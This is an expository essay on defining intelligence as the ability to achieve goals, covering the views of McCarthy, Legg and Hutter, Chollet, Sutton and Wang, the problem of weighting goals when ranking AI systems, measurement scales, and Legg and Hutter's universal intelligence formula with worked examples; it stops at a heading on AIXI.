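# Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and the difficulty of comparing AI systems across goals and across time

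## What it means to define intelligence by goals

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. The definition applies equally to a chess program, a crow and a chemist, and it replaces a vague question about minds with a testable one about what a system can do. But a system can be excellent at some goals and hopeless at others, so a comparison between two systems depends on the choice of goals. Comparisons across time have the same problem, because the tasks that researchers use to test AI systems change from year to year.

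### Achieving goals, and learning to achieve them

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He added that people, many animals and some machines have it, in varying kinds and degrees. But he did not think there was yet a solid definition that didn't refer to human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

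In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. In most of the definitions, intelligence is a property of an individual that interacts with its surroundings. It is related to the individual's success at some objective, and it depends on how well the individual adapts when objectives and surroundings change. Legg and Hutter summarized these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that observes and acts.

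A rival form of the definition emphasizes learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that high skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. It defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks not known in advance, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. The idea is older than AI benchmarks. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity".

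The two forms can give different results for the same individual. A young child learns quickly but can do little, while an adult can do a great deal but may learn more slowly. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats this as a question of time scale, asking whether the agent must handle the task now, after a little practice, or only eventually. In its example, two agents receive a reward between 0 and 1 each round. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. So even with a single goal, an evaluator has to choose the period over which to measure success.

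### Why the definition appeals

Researchers can apply a goal-based definition of intelligence without looking inside a system. Legg and Hutter did not mind whether an agent used a clever algorithm or an enormous table of stored answers, as long as it performed well across a wide range of situations. They held that consciousness, emotion and understanding matter to the measurement only where they measurably affect performance. This lets researchers compare machines without first settling whether machines can be conscious.

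The definition also applies to subjects that cannot take instructions. An experimenter cannot explain the goal of a test to a rat, but can reward it with food when it turns the right way. The rat's success can then be observed in its behaviour. Legg and Hutter used the same method for machines, with a numerical reward in place of food.

AI companies still define their targets by the goals a system can achieve. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) quotes two examples. A framework from Google DeepMind defines "competent" artificial general intelligence (AGI) as performance equal to the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The two definitions cover different goals, since DeepMind's excludes physical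 work and OpenAI's excludes work that nobody pays for.

The definition has awkward cases, such as a thermostat, which also achieves its goal. But comparing systems is difficult even when everyone agrees that they are intelligent.

### Goals, environments and skill

A *goal* is an outcome, or a rule for scoring outcomes, that an evaluator uses to judge a system's success. An *environment* is the situation the system acts in, including what it can observe and how the world responds to its actions. *Skill* is how well a system achieves one goal in one kind of environment.

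Legg and Hutter illustrate these terms with a small game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds on average, while guessing zero or two wins a quarter.

If the environment changes so that each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the player who always guesses one head wins only 18% of rounds, while a player who always guesses two wins 81%. If the coins are fair but the goal changes so that wrong guesses win the money, always guessing one head still wins half the time, but always guessing zero wins three quarters. The players are the same in every version, but the one who does best in the original game is beaten in both of the others.

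### From goal-dependence to weighting

The argument from here to the problem of ranking is short.

1. Success is always success at something. Until someone fixes a goal, a system's behaviour is neither a success nor a failure.
2. A test of success therefore measures a skill, which belongs to one goal in one kind of environment.
3. Intelligence, on either form of the definition, covers many goals. The evidence for it is a list of results, one for each goal.
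4. Two systems can each lead on part of the list.
5. When that happens, an evaluator who wants one overall order has to decide how much each goal counts. That decision is a *weighting*. Leaving a goal out gives it a weight of zero, and counting all goals equally is a weighting as well.
6. So an overall ranking of such systems needs a weighting of goals, and the test results alone do not supply one.

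*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that if an AI system has only one goal, the accuracy of its predictions could be used to measure its ability to achieve that goal. If a system has several goals, an evaluator must also consider how varied the goals are and how they differ.

Suppose two systems, A and B, take a chess test and a translation test, each scored from 0 to 100.

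| System | Chess | Translation | Average, equal weights | Average, 40% chess and 60% translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 48 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 50 | 54 |

Equal weights put A ahead, 55 to 50. Reducing the weight on chess to 40% and raising the other to 60% puts B ahead, 54 to 48. A leads whenever chess gets more than 5/11 of the weight, or about 45%, and B leads when it gets less. Two evaluators can therefore prefer different systems because they value chess differently, even if neither is mistaken about the systems.

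The way of combining scores matters too. The averages above are arithmetic means. A geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, punishes uneven profiles. With equal weights it gives A 42.4 and B 45.8, so B wins on the same scores and the same weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) contains a real instance. OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored 100 on four areas of general knowledge and 0 on a fifth, culture. The arithmetic mean is 80.0, and the paper's geometric mean is 6.3. (A strict geometric mean would be zero; the 6.3 implies that a tiny positive number stood in for the 0.)

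Giving every ability equal weight is still a choice about how much each one matters. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human-level cognition into ten domains and gives each 10% of the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds objects that this treats very different failures as equivalent. Scoring 90% on processing speed and 0% on long-term memory adds 9 points to the total, and so does scoring 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. Reynolds thinks a system that retains nothing from one session to the next lacks something essential to general intelligence, whereas a slow one does not. That seems right for many purposes and is a reason to weight memory more heavily than speed, but a different purpose could support different weights.

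Defining intelligence by learning does not avoid the problem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that such definitions provide a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while definitions based on performance require an ever-growing set of benchmarks. But one system may learn board games quickly and languages slowly while another does the reverse, and comparing them requires deciding how much each kind of learning counts. Chollet concedes this by including a value for each task in his formal definition, and he describes these values as setting a "subjective frame of reference". For human-like intelligence, he would put high value on tasks that matter to people and none on tasks irrelevant to human experience. Legg and Hutter tried to find weights that depend on no culture or species by giving simpler environments more weight, but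 they still called the problem of weighting performance in different areas "fundamental".

### When one system dominates

The choice of weights doesn't affect the order under *dominance*, where one system does at least as well as another on every goal considered and better on at least one. If A's translation score were 75 instead of 20, A would lead by 60 points on chess and 5 on translation. Any weighted average of those leads is positive, so A would win whatever the weights. It would also win on the geometric mean. The weights would still affect the size of A's lead, which could be anything from 5 to 60 points.

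Dominance does occur between real systems. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 scores 27% overall and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and ties it in the other three. Changing the equal weights that Reynolds objects to therefore cannot put GPT-4 ahead. At most, it could produce a tie, if all the weight went to the three tied domains.

A looser version supports some of Legg and Hutter's rankings. They compare an agent that acts at random with one that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The table-keeper does better in almost every environment, so it ranks higher under almost any sensible weighting. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would easily beat the table-keeper at chess but fail at trivial tasks that the table-keeper can learn. Legg and Hutter rank Deep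 Blue lower, but that ranking depends on how they weight the environments.

The choice of weights sometimes matters little in practice. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the capabilities of six AI systems and weighted them by their importance to each of 18 work activities. The ranking of the systems changed very little from one activity to the next, though it changed somewhat more for activities that relied heavily on social cognition and language. Stronger general-purpose models may often be stronger at nearly everything, but the result covers only six systems and one family of tasks. There is little reason to expect the same result when comparing a chess engine with a translation system.

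### When the tests change between years

Comparing systems across time is more complicated because the goals can change too. Suppose the original A, which scored 90 on chess and 20 on translation, would have scored 10 on programming if anyone had tested it. By the time its developer releases a successor two years later, testers have lost interest in chess and replaced it with programming.

| System | Chess | Translation | Programming | Old test (chess and translation) | New test (translation and programming) |
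|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 15 |
| A's successor | 95 | 40 | 50 | 67.5 | 45 |

The successor is better at all three tasks, but the published score fell from 55 in the first year to 45 in the second. The drop combines an improvement in the systems with a switch to goals that are harder for them, so someone who saw only the published scores would wrongly conclude that the systems had got worse.

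Running both systems on both tests separates the change in the system from the change in the test, though not in a unique way. The successor scores 12.5 points higher on the old test and 30 points higher on the new one. Both figures are correct, and which one measures the progress made in those two years depends on which goals count.

Real tests drift in this way. Some intelligence tests for people include memory and arithmetic tasks, which Legg and Hutter note are trivial for a machine and so reveal little about it. Drift is also built into some definitions. The AI textbook author Elaine Rich described AI as the study of getting computers to do what people currently do better, and *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) calls this "temporally contingent" because the list of such tasks shrinks as machines improve. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, avoids the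 drift but relies on what *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) calls stability, the assumption that some fixed set of tasks can reliably represent intelligence or capability.

### Order and distance: two kinds of scale

A ranking shows only which system is ahead. Many claims about AI, such as that one model improved twice as much as another, need a stronger kind of measurement. The usual vocabulary for kinds of measurement comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information (*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, 1946).

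On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the scores has meaning. If days are sorted into cold, mild and hot, numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 conveys the same information as numbering them 1, 2 and 50. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios, however, change with the conversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

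Often nobody has shown that the intervals on a test's scale are equal. The step from 30 to 40 on the chess test, for example, may not be as large as the step from 80 to 90. If the chess scores are only ordinal, replacing each with ten times its square root loses no information, since the order stays the same. A's 90 becomes 94.9 and B's 30 becomes 54.8. With the original translation scores and equal weights, A now averages 57.4 and B 62.4, so a change that preserved the order of scores on one test has reversed the overall ranking. Dominance is immune to this because it uses only the order of scores on each goal, while a weighted average also uses the distances between them.

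Stevens thought that psychologists measured intelligence on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". He said that, strictly, they should not average such scores, but he saw no good in banning a practice that often led to fruitful results. Some statisticians have disputed his scheme, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, but it is still used for AI. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives, as a hypothetical example of an interval scale, a capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models used to infer ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With such a score, one could say that a model gained as much this year as last year, but not that it had become twice as capable, because the scale's zero would be arbitrary, as in Celsius.

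## Hard cases for the definition: the thermostat, the billionaire and the uninterested child

Critics say the goal-based definition of intelligence includes things that nobody would call intelligent and leaves out things that most people would. A thermostat achieves its goal, and a billionaire achieves more than a poorer person who is just as clever. A bored child may solve puzzles without having any such goal, and a machine may get every answer right by looking it up. Defenders can repair the definition in each case, though the repairs usually have drawbacks.

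### What has a goal?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a thermostat seems to have a little, because it keeps a room at 20 degrees. Anyone who replies that a thermostat doesn't really have a goal has to explain what a real goal is, and whether a chess program has one.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), includes the thermostat. *The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016) starts from McCarthy's definition and lists a person, a thermostat, a chess program and a corporation as things that achieve goals to various degrees and in various senses. Sutton sees no need for a sharp line between the intelligent and the unintelligent.

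Sutton explains goals using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a stance, which is a way for an observer to look at a system. On this view, a system has a goal for a given observer if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". Understanding here includes predicting and controlling. A homeowner who opens a window in January can predict that the heating will come on just by knowing that the thermostat keeps the room warm. A repairman called because the heating has failed to come on has to know how the thermostat works. In an old one, a piece of metal bends as the air cools and tips a drop of mercury, which starts the furnace. The thermostat therefore has a goal for the homeowner but not for the repairman. Similarly, a weak chess player does best to assume that the computer is trying to checkmate him, but the programmer, who knows that it doesn't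 look very far ahead, may predict its moves better by thinking about how it searches.

Sutton's criterion removes the puzzle about whether a system's goals are real, but it also makes intelligence relative to the observer. If the programmer studies her chess computer until thinking of it as trying to win no longer helps her, then for her it stops being a goal-achieving system, and so stops being intelligent, though it plays exactly as before. People also see goals too easily. OpenEvo's *Goals, Behaviors, and Outcomes* notes that even simple animated shapes can seem to people like agents with goals, and that the habit of thinking about goals sometimes misleads them. Sutton's criterion offers some protection because it requires the description to be useful, which is a stricter test than whether it comes naturally.

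Sutton has sometimes applied the criterion more strictly. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack one. In his view, predicting the next word doesn't count as a goal because it doesn't change the world. By his 2016 standard, whether a model has a goal should depend on the observer. Someone who asks a language model to fix a program may predict its behaviour best by assuming that it will try to get the program to run. Sutton did allow in the interview that a model working on a mathematics problem can have the goal of finding a proof, and that someone has in some way given it that goal.

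Another approach is to look inside the system. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* treats a system as goal-directed, roughly, if its mechanism separates into a goal and a process that pursues it. A thermostat arguably passes that test, with its dial as the goal and its switch as the process. But the thermostat does badly on a further condition, that the process can achieve the goal in a broad range of environments, because it can do nothing about an empty fuel tank. In a 2001 note, Sutton made a similar point with an example from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water stays trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog that gets trapped keeps trying until it finds a way around. Sutton took this pursuit of fixed ends by varying means to be the essence of purpose. A thermostat has only one means, which puts it closer to the bubble. But one of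 the definition's main attractions is that researchers can apply it without looking inside a system, and inspecting mechanisms gives that up. James's test, for its part, works only if the observer already knows what the frog is trying to reach.

An evaluator who only wants to compare systems can avoid most of these problems by choosing the goal herself. If she counts a steady 20 degrees as success, she doesn't have to decide whether the thermostat wants anything. The thermostat then scores well at holding a temperature and zero at chess, translation and finding fuel, which describes it reasonably well. Goals are set this way in most AI tests. The drawback is that the goals now come openly from the evaluator.

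### Money, power and the "computational part"

The online essay *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* objects to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It argues that a gift of a billion dollars would vastly increase its author's ability to achieve goals without making the author more intelligent, at least until some of the money was spent on education. Strength, attractiveness, charisma and friends in high places raise the same problem.

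The same objection applies to political leaders. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and being asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the criticism and added that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He considers such leaders competent and clever, but thinks their power comes mainly from the authority and trust that let them get many people to work with them. As an opposite case, he cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

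McCarthy's phrase "computational part" already suggests a repair. The natural way to isolate that part is to give two people the same resources and see who does better. Suppose Ana and Ben each attempt the same 100 goals, once with $1,000 and once with a fortune. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Goals achieved with $1,000 | Goals achieved with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 60 |
| Ben | 30 | 80 |

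Comparing a rich Ana with a poor Ben, 60 to 30, would be unfair. With equal resources, Ana leads by 10 when both are poor, and Ben leads by 20 when both are rich. Perhaps she improvises well and he is good at directing a large staff. Both abilities are plausibly computational. So equalizing resources removes the unfairness, but we still have to choose the level of resources, and in this case that choice determines who ranks higher.

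A commenter on the essay about capabilities and resources defends Legg and Hutter differently. The commenter argues that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, so it belongs to the environment. The agent in Legg and Hutter's formal theory is more like an algorithm, which brings only its reasoning to each new environment. On this view, the objection confuses power, which is success in one fixed environment, with success across many. The essay's author replies that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the body in humans. The commenter answers that an algorithm can have social skills built in but cannot be physically strong, though the boundary is less clear for an agent that is itself part of the world. I see no error in this reading of the mathematics, but it implies that some charisma counts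 as intelligence.

Computing power is the hard case for AI systems. Money lies outside the computational part of an ability, but the chips it buys seem to lie inside. McCarthy wrote that chess programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and he took any need for so much computation as a sign that programmers did not yet know how to do the task efficiently. Yet he pointed to speed and memory when he discussed differences in intelligence between people. So computing power can look like intelligence in a person but like a substitute for it in a machine. If a developer moves a chess program to a computer 100 times faster, it will beat the same program running on the old one. An evaluator can count that as a gain in intelligence or in resources, and McCarthy's definition doesn't settle which.

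The essay on capabilities and resources suggests another way to refine the definition. Intelligence helps an agent both choose good plans and carry them out, whereas wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. Someone who wants to reduce the risk of human extinction could use either knowledge or a billion dollars, but knowledge is more likely to improve their choice of what to work on. This captures much of the ordinary distinction between intelligence and advantages such as wealth. But a plan is good only relative to what the agent values, so an evaluator who uses this refinement has to know the agent's values as well as its results.

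The case of the political leader also depends on what the evaluator is comparing. Much of what a head of state achieves is the work of a government and the millions of people who obey it. If the government is the agent, we learn little about the leader from its success. The same question arises for AI. A commenter on Patel's essay imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of a model cooperating on shared goals. An evaluator could compare one copy with one person, or the whole group with a company, and might get different answers.

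### The child who doesn't care

Suppose a psychologist gives a girl a set of puzzles, and she solves them quickly and correctly without caring about the result. She has clearly shown ability, but solving the puzzles was not her goal, so a definition based on success at one's own goals would ignore that ability. Her equally able brother looks out of the window and leaves the page blank, so he seems unable to do the puzzles if he is judged by results.

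*On the universal definition of intelligence* raises the problem that definitions based on reward can misjudge someone who doesn't want the reward. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, researchers offered children a treat, or more of it if they waited. A child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait, so his impatience is poor evidence about his foresight. Comparisons between people and machines have the same weakness. In a puzzle game, an AI system probably plays only for the score, while a person may sacrifice some points to enjoy the game more.

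To repair the definition, we can distinguish the goals a system has from the goals others can give it. Intelligence then means how well the system would do if it took on a given goal. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* gives the example of a servant, who can be intelligent in pursuing someone else's goals. The commenter also gives the reverse example of bacteria, which seek food and avoid hazards but are not intelligent.

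In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) make a similar repair by defining a person's intelligence as a maximal capacity, meaning what the person can do when trying rather than what they typically do. They report a correlation of only about 0.45 between overall intelligence and typical intellectual engagement, which is roughly how much a person tends to seek out and enjoy thinking. The two therefore share about 20% of their variation (0.45 squared), so many able people don't make a habit of using their ability.

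But nobody can observe a maximal capacity directly. A high score shows that the capacity is at least that high, unless the score was due to luck. A low score might reflect a lack of ability, a lack of effort or a misunderstanding of the instructions. Someone testing a child can offer a better prize, and someone testing a language model can rewrite the request, but neither can rule out that another attempt would have gone better.

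Systems also differ in which goals they can take on. A thermostat accepts only a temperature and a chess engine only a chess position, while a language model accepts almost any request a person can put into words. If an evaluator tests only the goals both systems accept, the comparison may leave out most of what one of them can do. If she includes the other goals too, the narrower system scores zero on goals its designers never meant it to pursue.

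### Stored answers and novel goals

Many people would disagree with Legg and Hutter that a table of stored answers can count as intelligent. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2020) describes a fully pre-programmed factory robot as accurate and consistent "but not intelligent". The robot has skill, but it cannot adapt if the goal or the factory changes.

A partial defence of Legg and Hutter is that tables don't scale. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999 needs 100 million entries. For numbers of up to 20 digits it needs 10<sup>40</sup>, far more than anyone could store, while the method that children learn at school handles both. Sutton described a similar failure in chess. Many early programs relied on hand-written rules about which moves to make in which kinds of position. There were too many kinds of position and the rules interacted in unexpected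 ways, so the programs soon lost out to ones that searched for good moves themselves. A system that does well in a wide enough range of environments must therefore be working out some of its answers. But real tests are much narrower, and a published test with 500 questions requires a table with only 500 rows.

Gignac and Szodorai therefore require the goals to be novel. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. In practice, the system must complete a standardized task that it has not encountered before and that has agreed correct answers. They contrast intelligence with *achievement*, which is success in a domain after instruction or practice, and with *expertise*, which is mastery after extensive instruction or practice.

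Gignac and Szodorai's best example is memory for digits. The typical adult can repeat back a list of about seven. Two college students, known as DD and SF, practised for around 250 hours and reached 68 and 82. After another 350 hours, DD reached 106. Yet this training seems to improve almost nothing else. In one study they cite, practising with digits did not improve memory for letters, and practising with digits on a screen did not even improve memory for digits read aloud. DD had a real skill, but we can't infer from it that his memory in general was 15 times better than average.

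Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the AI systems of early 2024 showed more evidence of artificial achievement and expertise than of artificial intelligence, because developers often trained them on the content of the tests. Later systems can meet their criterion, most clearly by solving problems that nobody had solved before, since no stored answers to those problems exist.

The novelty requirement deals well with the table but is hard to apply. Novelty depends on what a system has encountered before, and a language model may have been trained on a large part of the internet. A task may be new to one system and familiar to another, in which case the same test measures intelligence in the first and achievement in the second. Even Gignac and Szodorai's own example of objective scoring, a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", depends on prior knowledge, since people can answer it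 only if they have come across the word before. An evaluator also still has to choose which novel goals to test. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, which discounts prior knowledge and practice, is a more formal response to the same objection.

### Adaptation with limited resources

Some researchers would rather replace the definition than revise it. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* cites a survey of researchers and engineers in which 56% agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions.

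*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) distinguishes a system's problem-solving ability at time *t*, *S(t)*, from the rate at which that ability changes, *S′(t)*. Wang calls *S(t)* skill and regards *S′(t)* as closer to intelligence. A table of stored answers can have a very high *S(t)*, but its *S′(t)* is zero. Suppose one system scores 90 on a test and still scores 90 a month later, while another improves from 20 to 50. By Wang's measure, the second system is more intelligent because it gained about a point a day, though the first is still more skilled.

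This also explains why a single test can work reasonably well for people but badly for machines. Wang assumes that people start life with roughly similar abilities, so those who score higher at a given age have generally learned faster. Computer systems start with very different abilities, depending on what their developers built in, so their final scores don't measure how fast they learned.

Wang's definition handles the billionaire case fairly well because it includes coping with scarce resources as part of intelligence. When he compares versions of his AI system, NARS, he counts more efficient use of time and memory as greater intelligence. By that standard, moving a program to a faster computer would not make it more intelligent.

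Critics mostly object that adaptation is too broad. Gignac and Szodorai point out that skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, and that birds migrate partly by instinct. Requiring the system to process information may rule out skin, but perhaps not birds. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

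Wang's definition contains no goals, but measuring intelligence under it requires choosing some, because *S(t)* is a score on a set of problems and *S′(t)* is the rate of improvement on those problems. Wang acknowledges that practical tests have to use concrete problems and that choosing them inevitably introduces bias. Even among versions of NARS, he expects only a partial order, in which some pairs of versions can't be ranked, because the result may depend on the environment and the task.

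Where a ranking is possible, Wang suggests scoring a system by the percentage of comparable systems it beats. He notes that such a score holds only for a time. A system that beats 80 of 100 others scores 80, but if developers then release 100 better systems, the unchanged system scores 40.

### Prediction and benefit

*On the universal definition of intelligence* proposes an alternative, that intelligence is the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The paper rejects prediction alone as a definition because a weather-forecasting system would then count as intelligent. Prediction alone seems to avoid the need for goals, since a forecast is right or wrong whatever anyone wants, but it would also make a person intelligent for foreseeing rain even if they left their umbrella at home.

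Intelligence therefore depends heavily on the second half of the definition, which the paper calls *gainability*. Gainability consists of thinking of possible actions and judging the value of the states they lead to. In one of the paper's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil for now, expecting it to get cheaper. The other reserves oil presses at a reasonable price and makes a fortune by renting them out when demand is high. The paper concludes that the second person is more intelligent, though their predictions were equally good.

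Benefit still depends on goals. In the paper, it depends on the subject's own beliefs and desires, so pursuing marshmallows is intelligent for someone who wants them, and self-sacrifice can be intelligent for someone who cares more about family. That is a sensible account of individual choices, but it gives an evaluator no common standard for comparing two subjects who want different things. It is even less clear what would benefit a language model, unless someone assigns it a goal. The billionaire problem also remains, because reserving oil presses takes money, and a poor person with the same foresight and idea might have gained nothing.

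The predictive half also has the problem of weighting. The paper distinguishes the slow, self-prompted prediction involved in planning from the fast prediction involved in dodging a truck, and recommends different tests for the two. Combining the results into one score would require deciding how much each kind matters.

### Intelligence before goals

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, go further. They object that Legg and Hutter's definition takes for granted an agent, an environment separate from it and a set of goals. In their view, general intelligence starts earlier, with the formation of the problems to be solved. A baby learning to talk, for example, forms its goals as it makes sense of its surroundings, rather than starting with a clear goal and looking for the means. They call this process open-ended intelligence and describe it as self-organization, through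 which agents, their boundaries and their goals gradually form.

Of the three rivals, this is the only one that does without goals given in advance, but it gives up measurement to do so. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that the fewer assumptions one makes, the harder it is to make the concept concrete and formal. They offer no way to say that one such process is more intelligent than another, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a rule for judging what the processes produce. Such a rule would be a goal in the evaluator's sense, even if the agents had none at the start.

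Weinbaum and Veitas also reject as absurd the idea that a "universal goal" could remove the dependence on particular goals. Any sequence of actions that served one part of such a goal would harm another part. Heating a room, for example, serves the goal of keeping it warm but defeats the goal of keeping it cold. This argument shows that no agent can pursue every goal at once, but it does not rule out testing an agent on one goal at a time, in separate environments, and averaging the results, as Legg and Hutter's formal measure does.

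## Legg and Hutter's measure: averaging over every goal

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing goals by including every goal that a computer could simulate. Their measure, universal intelligence, is a weighted sum of an agent's success at all these goals. The weights come from the theory of computation rather than from anyone's view of what matters. If this worked, a chess engine and a translation system would have scores on the same scale, and the scale would not shift as technology changed. But the weights depend on a programming language that someone has to choose.

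### The formula, term by term

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

where:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
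- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
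- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit.

The sign Σ stands for adding up weight times expected reward over every environment in E.

The formula has no separate term for the goal, because the rewards in each environment define it. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments, and E contains both. To test an agent on a goal, an evaluator only has to write an environment that rewards achieving it. The agent also has to work out what the rewards are for, so a low score may mean that it never discovered the goal.

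Legg and Hutter limit total reward to avoid having to choose a time scale. Researchers often discount later rewards by a fixed factor instead. With a factor of 0.95 per round, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and Legg and Hutter point out that for any such horizon, some task requires a longer one. If each environment can give out at most one point in total, its program determines how much early and late success count. The weighting of environments therefore also determines how much each time scale counts.

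### Why simple environments count most

E is infinite, so its members can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think intelligence includes using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. With weights that favour simplicity, an agent that bets on simple patterns gains more than it loses.

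An environment's weight depends on how simple it is, not on how easy it is to succeed in. An environment with an enormously complicated world could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every agent would succeed in it, but it would have a low weight because its program is long.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does seem to have a gap, because Occam's razor concerns which explanations to believe, while the weights determine how much each success counts. Using the razor to justify the weights requires assuming that agents are more likely to meet simple environments than complex ones, or that success in simple ones matters more. Neither assumption is obvious for a language model that people use for tax law and software.

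### A score from three environments

Legg and Hutter describe two small games that can show how the sum works. In the alternation game, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each round, and in round k it earns 2<sup>−k</sup> if its action differs from its previous one. The first action earns nothing because there is no previous action, so a perfect player earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

The other game models a playground slide. At the bottom in round k, the agent can rest for a reward of 2<sup>−k−4</sup> or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in round k + 1 whatever it does, and earns 2<sup>−k−1</sup>. An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or 1/3 in total.

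Suppose that E contained only these two games and chess, with a reward of 1 for winning. A generalist alternates and climbs but loses at chess. A specialist wins at chess but otherwise repeats the same action, so it earns nothing from alternation and always rests on the slide. (The program lengths are invented.)

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
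|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Slide | 7 bits | 1/128 | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| Chess | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0182 | 0.0005 |

The generalist's score is about 37 times the specialist's. Perfect chess adds less than one-millionth to the specialist's total, which is why Deep Blue scores so low. A real program for chess would be much longer than 20 bits, so chess would add even less.

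Giving simple environments more weight also makes differences between scores hard to interpret. Once a system has mastered the simple environments, even a large improvement in a complicated one barely changes its total. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from the senses.

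### AIXI, the highest scorer by construction

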